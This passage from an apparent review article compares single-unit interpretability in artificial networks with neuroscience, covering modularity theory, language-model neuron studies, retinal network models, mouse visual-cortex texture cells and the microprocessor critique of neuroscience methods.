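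In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when this happens for a linear code. In the example, the test is to plot every possible combination of a and b and draw the tightest outline around them that has no dents. Separate neurons are most efficient if the outline encloses a circle of radius 1. A full square does, but the diamond formed by |a| + |b| ≤ 1 does not. Gradually trimming the square's four corners would make mixing more efficient once about 17% of the area had gone. Removing the same amount from the middle would change nothing, because the offsets depend only on the extremes.

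The factors can therefore be strongly correlated and still belong in separate neurons, as long as every combination of their extreme values sometimes occurs.

The same reasoning applies to rhythms. If one rhythm is exactly twice as fast as another and they start together, the fast one peaks whenever the slow one is at its lowest. Their sum never falls below −1.13, compared with −2 for unrelated rhythms, so a neuron that mixes them needs a smaller offset. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks of ReLUs to produce pairs of rhythms. Individual units carried both rhythms when one frequency was a multiple of the other, but only one rhythm each when the ratio was irrational.

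### Tests in artificial networks and rodents

In another test, Dorrell and colleagues showed a ReLU network images with one bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions the pixel had within that region. When all combinations occurred, each unit represented either the region or the position. Removing combinations at the corners of the nine-by-nine grid made the units increasingly mix the two, but removing the whole diagonal did not.

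The evidence from animals comes from two 2019 studies of grid cells that seemed to conflict. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid pattern, but the cells still carried only spatial information. Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern warped towards the rewards, so the cells carried information about both space and reward.

Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to where the rewards could appear. Boccara's animals had rewards in fixed places throughout a day, so some combinations of position and reward were impossible. Butler's animals alternated between fixed rewards and randomly scattered ones, so every combination could occur, although reward and position were still correlated. An earlier explanation by Whittington and colleagues required reward and position to be independent, but they weren't in either experiment.

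Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They trained recurrent networks to track their position and their displacement from a reward, and varied the share of rooms with fixed rewards. The units kept position and reward separate until every room had fixed rewards, then mixed them.

This explanation accounts for existing results, and many other differences between two laboratories could matter. Dorrell and colleagues say that the theory needs experimental validation. One test would be to record the same cells while gradually reducing how often rewards appear in random places. If the theory is right, the cells should stay purely spatial until such rewards become very rare. They may stop being purely spatial slightly before these rewards disappear, because a network that tolerates small errors can ignore the rarest combinations.

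The theory also suggests that some reports of mixed selectivity are mistaken. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would classify units representing the third as mixed. Dorrell and colleagues accept that many neurons really are mixed, including cells that combine position and velocity to update the animal's sense of where it is.

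In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that single neurons can reveal which algorithm a circuit uses. They describe an XOR task with an extra input that also gives away the answer, by a margin that varies. A ReLU network uses two hidden units to read the extra input when the margin is large, but four units, one for each input pattern, when it is small. The method the network learned can therefore be seen by looking at its individual units.

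They expect that dendrites, ion channels and spiking usually have little effect on which algorithm the brain uses, though they mention neurons that compute with spike timing as an exception. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where researchers often don't know what the task is.

### Preferred axes in brains and networks

If single neurons are a natural unit, different brains should have similar neurons. Comparisons based on weighted mixtures of units cannot show this. Suppose one network has units that follow a and b, two uncorrelated signals with equal variance, and another has units that follow (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Weighted mixtures convert one network's units into the other's perfectly, but the best correlation between single units is only 0.71.

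Soft matching, a measure that Khosla and Williams (2023) introduced in *Soft Matching Distance*, detects this difference. It pairs units with similar responses and, unlike strict one-to-one matching, works when the networks have different numbers of units. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) extends the measure so that some units can remain unmatched. In deep networks, the maximally exciting images were similar for well-matched units but different for unmatched ones.

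Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found preferred axes in recordings from several brain systems and in vision and hearing networks. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brain systems and networks that process the same sense. This is a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it doesn't show how strong the agreement is.

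The agreement with artificial networks helps explain where the axes come from. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that these networks develop units selective for categories such as faces and food without any information that the categories matter to people, so the same preferences in neurons need not come from that importance. It proposes that the axes help performance under constraints such as the activation function. This fits Yamins and Nayebi's theorem that matching networks with ReLUs must match unit by unit.

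Studies of particular brain areas have also compared single units with single neurons. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* used recordings of 159 neurons in a face area of the macaque brain, made while the monkeys viewed 2,100 faces. The researchers trained a network to compress the same faces into a few separate factors, and it found 11, such as age and hairstyle. Single units of this network explained the activity of single neurons. The factors' labels are less certain than this match, since on average only 32% of human raters agreed on the most popular of 17 descriptions for a unit.

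Comparing a model's units with individual neurons can also distinguish models that predict equally well. In *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, models with and without a hierarchy predicted neurons in MT, a motion area of the primate brain, about equally well, but each neuron depended on fewer of the model's units in the hierarchical models. Khosla and colleagues likewise found that matching axes distinguished models that standard measures could not. This match therefore matters, along with predictive accuracy, when choosing a stand-in network whose units will be read.

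### Neurons with a preferred and a non-preferred feature

Neuroscientists usually describe a visual neuron by the image that excites it most. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* shows that this description can leave out the images that reduce the neuron's firing. The researchers recorded neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1 and V4, and built digital twins that predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Many others had a raised baseline firing rate, which some images increased and others reduced.

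For each of these graded neurons, the least exciting images had as much in common with one another as the most exciting ones did. A V4 neuron might respond to one combination of curves, colours and textures and fire below its baseline rate for another. The two features seemed largely unrelated and were usually not opposites, such as vertical and horizontal edges. Features that excited one neuron often suppressed another, and the pattern held across monkeys. The researchers found similar neurons in three visual areas of mice.

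The responses varied along an axis between the two features, but the axis describes them only roughly. In V4, an image's similarity to a neuron's most and least exciting images explained an average of 23% of the variance in the twin's predictions for graded neurons, and 13% for the more selective ones. These figures fell to 4% and 2% when random images replaced the two extremes. Most of the evidence comes from the twins' predictions. Recordings confirmed that images predicted to suppress graded neurons reduced their responses below baseline, but these tests used far fewer images, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4.

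These neurons fit the theory of non-negative coding only partly. In the worked example, the neuron that follows factor a has a baseline of 1 and fires above that as a rises and below it as a falls. A graded neuron could be doing this if its two features are the ends of one factor that researchers have not recognised. If the features are unrelated, mixing them saves a cell but uses much more energy. Suppose each feature is independently present in 10% of images, and energy is measured as the mean squared firing rate. Two separate neurons, each firing at 1 for its feature and 0 otherwise, use 0.2 together. One neuron that fires at 1 by default, 2 for the preferred feature alone and 0 for the non-preferred one alone uses 1.18, about six times as much. It also cannot distinguish an image with both features from one with neither.

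The researchers suggest that such neurons carry more information because they use more of their range. Even if that isn't why they exist, a feature search in a digital twin should cover both the image that excites a neuron and the one that suppresses it.

### How readable single artificial neurons are

By 2023, interpretability researchers had largely stopped treating single neurons as the unit of analysis in language models. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Researchers usually explained these mixed responses by superposition.

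In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He treats each sign of a neuron's activity as a separate "pole", so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By the same definition, a graded neuron in V4 could have one clean pole above its baseline and another below it.

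Cammarata thinks that many apparent mixtures develop from a single idea. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". This history connects two inputs that would look unrelated to an outsider. Cammarata also retracts the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across dog units, because no later unit reads the combination back out. The 90% figure is rough and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the researcher includes.

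Two studies from November 2026 support parts of this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a text had made the neuron fire or was random. They also found that most neurons have one clearly dominant role, although some are truly mixed.

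In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count a neuron adding unrelated concepts on different occasions, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

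Others disagree with Cammarata's claim or think it goes too far. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as mixtures that researchers need to take apart. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) if their prediction error can rise by at most 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had found that their model could stay within this limit with about 8% of the neurons they tested. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could hold an explanation with 286,000 parts in mind.

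It is also unclear how much of this applies to brains. The neurons in these language models can have negative outputs, so the argument from non-negative firing rates doesn't explain why they are readable. If anything, the theory suggests that cortical neurons should be easier to read, at least when they represent factors that can occur in every combination.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for features spread across many units. It takes the list of a network's activities, h, and computes a longer list of components, f = ReLU(Eh + c). It then approximates the original activities as Df + d. Training adjusts the weights E and D and the constants c and d to reduce the approximation error plus a penalty on the total of f, so that only a few components are active at once. In the example with three features and two units, the rule for reading A, B and C is the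 formula for f with three components. Researchers interpret each component as they would a neuron, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Researchers can apply the method to recordings in the same way, using firing rates in place of unit outputs. Ba's group used a network of this kind to separate the two signals in dopamine neurons. In those neurons, the mixture was visible in single cells, and researchers had already proposed a plausible meaning for the components.

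Brain recordings raise two difficulties that language models do not. First, researchers record only some of the neurons, so they can miss a feature entirely. In the three-feature example, a recording that missed unit 1 would show no response to A. Second, the penalty is designed for features that are usually absent, such as a word or an object, but an animal's position and running speed always have some value. A sparse autoencoder would probably divide such a variable into several components, each covering part of its range, and a researcher could mistake them for separate features.

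A component is also harder to test in an animal than a single neuron. To imitate feature B in the two-unit example, an experimenter would have to lower the first neuron's activity by 0.5 and raise the second's by 0.87 at the same time. With hundreds of neurons, the experimenter would need to control each one separately and know how strongly it responds to stimulation.

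## Two findings taken from artificial networks to the eye and the visual cortex

Researchers fitted a small artificial network to recordings from the salamander retina, analyzed its parts, and worked out which cells might produce several puzzling responses. They did not test the resulting hypotheses about circuits in an animal. Researchers studying the mouse visual cortex used a network to design images, showed them to living mice, and found neurons that resemble a type of unit already known from an image-recognition network. These experiments reveal little about how the circuit produces the responses.

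### A three-layer network for the salamander retina

The retina, at the back of the eye, processes images before the brain receives them. Photoreceptors respond to light, and bipolar cells pass the photoreceptors' signals to ganglion cells, whose axons run to the brain. Amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, adjust the signals on the way. Bipolar and amacrine cells are interneurons, which connect other neurons within a circuit. ON cells respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells when it gets darker.

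Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, recorded ganglion cells from larval tiger salamanders while showing the retina about 50 minutes of photographs. The photographs jittered slightly, as the image in an eye does during a steady gaze, and the view changed every second. The researchers analysed 26 reliable cells from three recordings and fitted one network to each recording. Only one of the 26 was a pure ON cell, so the results provide little evidence about such cells.

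They expected to need three layers because signals in the retina pass through three strong thresholds: at the output of the bipolar cells, at the output of the amacrine cells, and where the ganglion cells fire. The network's first layer has eight channels. A channel is one set of weights applied at each of 36 × 36 positions, so the layer has 10,368 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of a patch of the image over the previous 400 ms. The second layer has eight more channels, which combine the outputs of nearby first-layer units. The units in both layers are ReLUs, and the last layer has one softplus unit for each ganglion cell.

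The predictions for a minute of new images came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability. The researchers estimated this limit from 5 to 10 repeats, and it would be higher with more repeats.

### Comparing units with recorded interneurons

The network was trained only on ganglion cell responses, so training did not force its inner units to resemble real interneurons. To test whether they did, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used recordings of 43 interneurons from other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could be either. They showed the network the same flickering checkerboard used in those recordings. For each cell, they looked for the unit whose total, before the ReLU, correlated best with the cell's voltage.

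The best matches between a network unit and a recorded interneuron were about as close as the best matches between two recorded interneurons. Matching each neuron to a single unit is a stricter test than predicting it from a weighted mixture of units. The search covered 16 channels at every position, and with so many candidates some good matches could arise by chance. But each cell matched its channel only in one small area of the image, as a real counterpart would. Networks that started from different random weights also ended up with very similar units.

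The layers correspond only roughly to types of cell. Some amacrine cells closely matched units in the first layer, which otherwise most resembles bipolar cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect the network would need more than eight channels in each layer if each unit could only excite or only inhibit, as most retinal neurons do.

### Effects the network reproduced

The researchers then showed the network artificial stimuli from earlier experiments on the retina. For comparison, they tested networks fitted to the same retinas' responses to white noise, a random black-and-white flicker.

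| Effect | What real ganglion cells do | Network fitted to photographs | Network fitted to white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast adaptation | Respond faster and less sensitively at high contrast | Reproduced | Faster, but not less sensitive |
| Latency coding | Respond earlier to stronger flashes | Reproduced | Much weaker |
| Frequency doubling | Respond twice per cycle to stripes that swap back and forth | Reproduced | Reproduced |
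| Polarity reversal | Switch between preferring dark and bright as the scene changes | Reproduced | Weaker |
| Motion reversal | Fire a burst when a moving bar turns back | Reproduced | Weaker |
| Motion anticipation | Shift their activity towards the front of a moving bar | Reproduced | Slightly weaker |
| Omitted flash | Fire a large burst when a regular series of flashes stops | Reproduced | Absent |

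The photographs contained no separately moving objects and no regular flashes, so the network had not simply memorised these effects. At first it did not reproduce the behaviour of some ganglion cells, which respond when an object moves differently from its background but not when the whole scene moves together. Nothing in the training images had moved against a background, and new networks trained on the retina's responses to films of swimming fish did show the effect. When a network fails to reproduce a response, the cause may therefore be its training stimuli rather than its design.

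*Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* describes a related test, in which a convolutional network fitted to ordinary photographs predicted how recorded ganglion cells would respond to small changes in an image, including how their sensitivity varied from image to image.

### Measuring what each unit contributes

Reproducing an effect doesn't explain it. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, developed a way to find out which units are responsible, using an earlier network of the same design. They define the contribution of a first-layer unit as

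contribution = unit's total × average slope.

The slope is how much the ganglion cell's output changes for a small change in the unit's total. It varies with the stimulus because ReLUs switch on and off. The method therefore fades the stimulus in from a blank grey screen to full strength and averages the slope along the way. If the ganglion cell's output is zero for the blank screen, the units' contributions add up exactly to its response.

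In the invented corner circuit, for example, V and H each put out 4 for a complete L, and the corner unit C puts out 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. As the L fades in from dark, V and H rise together, and C puts out 0 until each reaches 3, three-quarters of the way to full brightness. The slope of C's output with respect to either V or H is 0 up to that point and 1 after it, so it averages 0.25. V and H therefore contribute 4 × 0.25 = 1 each, which adds up to C's output of 2. Using only the slope at full brightness would give 4 each, or 8 in total.

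An input's contribution can differ from the effect of ablating it. V contributes half of C's response, but ablating V removes all of it, because C needs both inputs.

Tanaka and colleagues cut the network down in three steps:

1. They calculated the contributions of all 10,368 first-layer units.
2. They added up units that receive the same input. A flash that fills the screen drives every unit in a channel equally, which leaves eight contributions, one for each channel. A moving bar varies along only one axis, which leaves 8 × 36 = 288.
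3. They kept the channels with the largest contributions and connected them directly to the ganglion cell, using the average slopes as weights.

Two or three channels were enough for each of the four effects studied, but the weights in the third step change with the stimulus. For motion reversal, they quickly switch from negative to positive, which produces the burst. The reduced network therefore has few parts partly because its changing weights include the second layer's computation.

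### Circuit hypotheses for the retina

Both retinal papers use contributions to explain the same four effects, but their explanations differ in places.

| Effect | Tanaka and colleagues | Maheswaranathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latency coding | Fast OFF excitation, cut short by slow ON inhibition | Excitation cut short by later inhibition, within both the ON and the OFF pathways |
| Motion reversal | Inhibition cuts off late excitation, more strongly when the bar turns farther away | The same |
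| Motion anticipation | Inhibition that depends on direction removes the trailing edge of the activity | Excitation and inhibition mostly overlap, but uneven inhibition shifts the activity forwards |
| Omitted flash | One OFF channel and two ON channels | Two OFF channels and one ON channel with a two-phase response |

In latency coding, delayed inhibition can make a response peak earlier. Suppose a faint flash produces excitation of 2, 5, 6 and 3 in four successive moments and no inhibition, so the response peaks at the third moment. A flash twice as strong produces excitation of 4, 10, 12 and 6. If delayed inhibition removes 4 from the third moment and 6 from the fourth, the response is 4, 10, 8 and 0, which peaks at the second moment.

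Tanaka and colleagues considered their version consistent with all existing experiments, and other researchers had already proposed the same circuit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues then pointed out that OFF cells in the earlier experiments still showed latency coding when a drug blocked the ON pathway, which fits their own version better. An explanation derived from a network can therefore agree with the accepted view and still need correcting.

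Studying the network led to a new explanation for only one effect, the omitted flash response. If flashes arrive 6 to 12 times a second and then stop, ganglion cells fire a burst, and the delay before the burst grows with the interval between flashes. The retina must therefore keep some trace of the rhythm. One earlier theory was that bipolar cells oscillate at the rhythm of the flashes, but recordings from these cells did not show this. Another could explain the shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak.

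In the network that Tanaka and colleagues studied, an OFF channel produces the small responses to the regular flashes, and two ON channels produce the burst. One ON channel peaks early and sums its responses to several recent flashes, so it contributes more when they come in quick succession. The other peaks later and responds only to the last flash. The early channel's larger contribution in a fast series makes the burst peak sooner than in a slow one.

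Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified a different set of three channels, but the timing again depended on the balance between two of them. They then built a smaller network with only these three channels and no second layer, and it still reproduced the main features of the burst. This is better evidence than contributions alone, because the smaller network has no second layer whose effect could be hidden in changing weights. The network fitted to white noise, which produced no burst, also lacked the two-phase ON channel.

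The disagreement over which channels are ON and which are OFF makes it harder to look for these cells in a retina. It may reflect differences between the recorded retinas or between fits. Tanaka and colleagues proposed checking whether separately trained networks reduce to the same small circuit, which is important for the omitted flash. A direct test in an animal would be to silence one type of bipolar cell during a series of flashes and see whether the burst disappears or its peak stops shifting. Drug experiments suggest that the burst needs ON bipolar cells, but they do not distinguish between the two versions because both include an ON channel.

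### Units that detect a change from fine to coarse

*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* distinguishes between explaining how a circuit works, what it encodes and why. It cites the work on the salamander network as an example of "how". Its own method, which searches for the stimuli that best excite each ganglion cell in a mouse, addresses "what" and "why". Work on the visual cortex has mostly been about what neurons encode, and one finding closely resembles an earlier one in an artificial network.

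*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) described 15 units in one early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Their name refers to spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance, which is high in fine patterns and low in coarse ones. Nobody had expected to find such units. Many of the photographs that activate them most show a detailed object in front of a blurred background, such as the small feathers on a hummingbird's head.

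To identify the units, the researchers synthesised images that excite each one, looked for photographs that do the same, and measured responses to artificial patterns while changing the angle of the border and the difference in frequency. Each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 cover the full circle.

The weights show how the network builds these units. Most of their strong inputs come from two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse patterns, mostly regardless of angle. On one side of a detector's field, the fine group has positive weights and the coarse group has negative weights. On the other side, the signs are reversed. A simplified detector with equal weights is

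output = max(0, F₁ − C₁ + C₂ − F₂),

where F₁ and C₁ are the amounts of fine and coarse pattern on the left, and F₂ and C₂ are the amounts on the right.

| Image | Total | Detector | Mirror-image detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coarse left, fine right | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer often adds the outputs of detectors that face opposite ways, so its units respond to a change in frequency whichever side has the higher frequency. This works only because the ReLU turns negative values into zero. If the outputs could go negative, a detector and its mirror image would always cancel out.

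Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries, mostly between objects. The detectors also respond to changes in frequency where no object ends, so Schubert and colleagues do not call them boundary detectors. They found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always about 30% of the way through the network. The detectors in other networks also combine a fine group with a coarse one. The description of the wiring is approximate because it leaves out the nonlinear steps between some layers, and at least one input does not fit it neatly.

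### Twenty images for each mouse neuron

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) investigated which changes to an image leave a neuron's response strong. Finding the single image that a neuron responds to most strongly cannot show this, because a simple cell and a complex cell in the visual cortex could share the same one. The simple cell responds to stripes at a particular angle and position, while the complex cell responds to stripes at that angle in any position.

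They used a procedure called an inception loop, which alternates between the animal and a digital twin:

1. In the mouse, they recorded thousands of excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex while the awake animal saw 5,100 photographs, each for half a second.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. Its median accuracy was 0.71 of the highest correlation that noise allows, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.
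3. In the network, they synthesised the most exciting image for each chosen neuron, then 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible but still produced at least 85% of the best response.
4. The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons in the same mouse.

For the third step, a computer adjusts all 20 images together to minimise

average of max(0, 0.85 − r/r_best) − λ × d_min.

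Here r is the predicted response to an image, r_best is the response to the best image, and d_min is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two most similar images in the set. The first term penalises any image that excites the neuron too little. The second rewards variety, weighted by λ. Using the smallest distance instead of the average keeps the images from forming a few groups of near-copies.

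Ding and colleagues first checked the method on simulated cells, for which they knew the right answer. It produced 20 nearly identical images for simple cells and shifted stripes for complex cells. Real neurons covered the whole range between these extremes. Some responded to different pieces of one texture anywhere in their receptive field, the part of the scene to which a neuron responds. Many others had a receptive field with two parts, one that responded to a fixed pattern and one that responded to any piece of a particular texture.

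### What the living mice confirmed

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the network's 85% target. The table uses responses recorded in the mice to compare other images with the varied ones.

| Images shown | Response compared with the varied images |
|---|---|
| Best image with random changes | 55% |
| Photographs that resemble the best image | 63% |
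| Pieces of a texture across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Fixed pattern in one part, pieces of a texture in the other | 86% |

The images in the first two rows were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were, but they excited the neurons less. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change rather than any small change. The last two rows support the division into two parts. The mouse's cortex also responded differently to different varied images. From the activity of all the recorded neurons, a classifier identified which of two images the mouse had seen with a median accuracy of 80%.

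Ding and colleagues chose 500 neurons that tolerated a lot of variation, so the sample was not typical. They repeated the test on neurons picked at random from those that the network predicted well, about 79% of the cells in most recordings, and found the same pattern. Electrode recordings gave a similar range of results, so the pattern is unlikely to be an error of calcium imaging.

The link to fine and coarse patterns depends more on the network. In about three-quarters of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the part that responded to varied texture preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then gave the digital twins more than a million cut-outs from photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. The cut-outs that excited a neuron most tended to have an outline along the border between its two parts.

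Finally, the researchers replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes to vary frequency and angle separately. The twins predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would prefer an image with a border to uniform stripes. The preferred border was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, in angle alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. The researchers did not show the bird cut-outs or the striped versions to the mice. Doing so would be a fairly simple next experiment and would test the part of the finding that most resembles InceptionV1.

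Andreas Tolias, who helped lead the study, said in a University of Göttingen press release that such neurons carry the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background. Behavioural studies have found that mice can use texture to do this. But Ding and colleagues did not test whether the mice use these neurons to do it, and the similar units in InceptionV1 are only one of several inputs to the boundary detectors.

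### What the connectome adds

The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that complex cells tolerate changes in position because they combine inputs from simple cells. Ding and colleagues looked for such a hierarchy in the MICrONS mouse, using its digital twin and its partial wiring map. They first checked the approach in three other mice, where images from the same kind of twin produced 80% of the best response.

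They gave each neuron a diversity score, which is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. They compared 706 connected pairs of neurons with 18,162 control pairs, whose branches came close together but formed no synapse. In connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron, compared with a difference of 0.14 in control pairs.

This is weak evidence for a hierarchy built by synapses, because most of the difference also appears between neurons not connected by a synapse. On average, the receiving neurons in the connected pairs scored no higher than those in the control pairs, so the extra 0.02 probably comes from lower-scoring senders forming more of the connections. Ding and colleagues report separately that neurons with lower scores form more synapses for the same length of shared path (a correlation of −0.49). The two results are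 closely related and depend on the same 19 sending neurons in one mouse. The scores are also uncertain, because in the three other mice, scores from two ways of building the model had a correlation of only 0.46.

The analysis doesn't show how a neuron comes to prefer fine texture on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. That would require tracing many of the inputs to a single neuron and knowing what each prefers.

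### Whether the artificial finding guided the mouse experiment

The researchers most likely noticed the similarity to InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors after finding the neurons. The published paper gives no sign that InceptionV1 guided the experiment. Its introduction starts from simple and complex cells, and high-low frequency detectors appear only in the discussion, as a close parallel. The image search starts from each neuron's own best image and has no built-in preference for borders or differences in frequency. An early conference presentation, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2022), also describes the finding in terms of the older work on complex cells. The researchers may still have known about the artificial units, since Schubert and colleagues had published a year earlier.

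The mouse search apparently did not depend on the artificial finding. This makes the match better evidence that the two systems arrived at similar features, because researchers who expect a certain kind of neuron may be more likely to find it. But the match would be stronger evidence that interpretability speeds up neuroscience if the artificial units had guided the experiment. A match noticed afterwards also needs caution, since InceptionV1 has about 1,000 early units and a new type of neuron might resemble one of them by chance. But Schubert and colleagues had suggested in advance that natural vision might also detect differences in frequency.

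The similarity is also incomplete:

| | Units in InceptionV1 | Neurons in the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Most fine patterns | Any piece of a preferred texture |
| Coarse side | Most coarse patterns | One particular pattern |
| Evidence for the frequency preference | Direct tests on the units | Mostly predictions from digital twins |
| Wiring | Read from the weights | Unknown |

Ding and colleagues described the parallel more cautiously in their published paper than in the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025). In the preprint's abstract, they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". They left this out of the published abstract, and in the discussion they said only that the feature may be common to both.

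In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that neuroscientists had recently rediscovered in mice a computational mechanism that interpretability researchers had found in AI systems. He cited the case as an example of why he suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate will not matter for most interesting questions about circuits. Anthropic has an interest in the story because its co-founder Chris Olah was the first to notice the units in InceptionV1.

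Amodei is right about the order of events, and "rediscovered" doesn't imply that one finding led to the other. But "mechanism" is too strong, because the mouse experiments showed only what the neurons respond to, and only InceptionV1's wiring is known. The neurons could produce the same preference differently, for instance by using nonlinear branches where the network uses separate units. Until researchers compare the wiring, they can't tell from this case whether such details matter.

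Interpretability research and the mouse study shared a method. Schubert and colleagues had also synthesised varied images for a single unit, to check that they had not missed other patterns that excite it. Ding and colleagues adapted their version of the method from earlier work on units in artificial networks, and named their "texture cells" after similar units in those networks.

The wiring of InceptionV1 could still guide an experiment. If the mouse neurons work like the artificial units, their excitatory inputs should include neurons that prefer fine patterns in the variable part of the receptive field and neurons that prefer coarse patterns in the fixed part. Researchers could check this in the MICrONS mouse as they trace more of its connections. The artificial units also depend on inhibition from the opposite patterns. Testing for this in the mouse would require recordings of inhibitory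 neurons, which the MICrONS twin does not include.

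## Checking whether the explanation is right

An explanation drawn from an artificial network can be convincing but wrong. When researchers used neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, they got plausible but misleading results. The usual scores for comparing networks with brains have ranked the wrong network highest in tests where researchers knew the right one. A network may also recognise an object in what looks to people like noise, or match the brain only because of settings its builders chose. Silencing part of a system can mislead researchers because the rest of it reacts. Researchers have found ways to test for each of these problems.

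### Methods that mislead on a known system

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand it completely, from its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) up to the programs it runs. They used a simulation to record the state of every transistor while the chip started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour and each time a transistor turned on as a spike.

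| Method | What it seemed to show | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly prefer a certain brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
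| Use one region's past activity to predict another's (Granger causality) | In Pitfall, the accumulator, which holds results, does not affect the other number stores | It does affect them |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

They also removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, so a researcher could report having found "Donkey Kong transistors".

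No transistor is specialised for a game. Suppose one transistor carries a digit when the chip adds two numbers, and only Donkey Kong uses it during start-up. Removing the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but carrying a digit isn't specific to that game, and a fourth game might use it too. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Neuroscientists have the same problem, because almost any behaviour uses many operations at once.

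*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that a working display needs the video card, but she has not learned how the card works.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, objects that a chip is an unfair test of neuroscience's methods. Engineers design a chip's layers separately, so that a game's programmer can ignore the transistors. Brains and artificial networks learn through many small adjustments that improve the whole system's behaviour. The post suggests that this ties the activity of individual parts more closely to the outside world. It also notes that similar methods have found many interpretable units in artificial networks, but accepts that nobody can explain brains or language models as completely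 as a chip.

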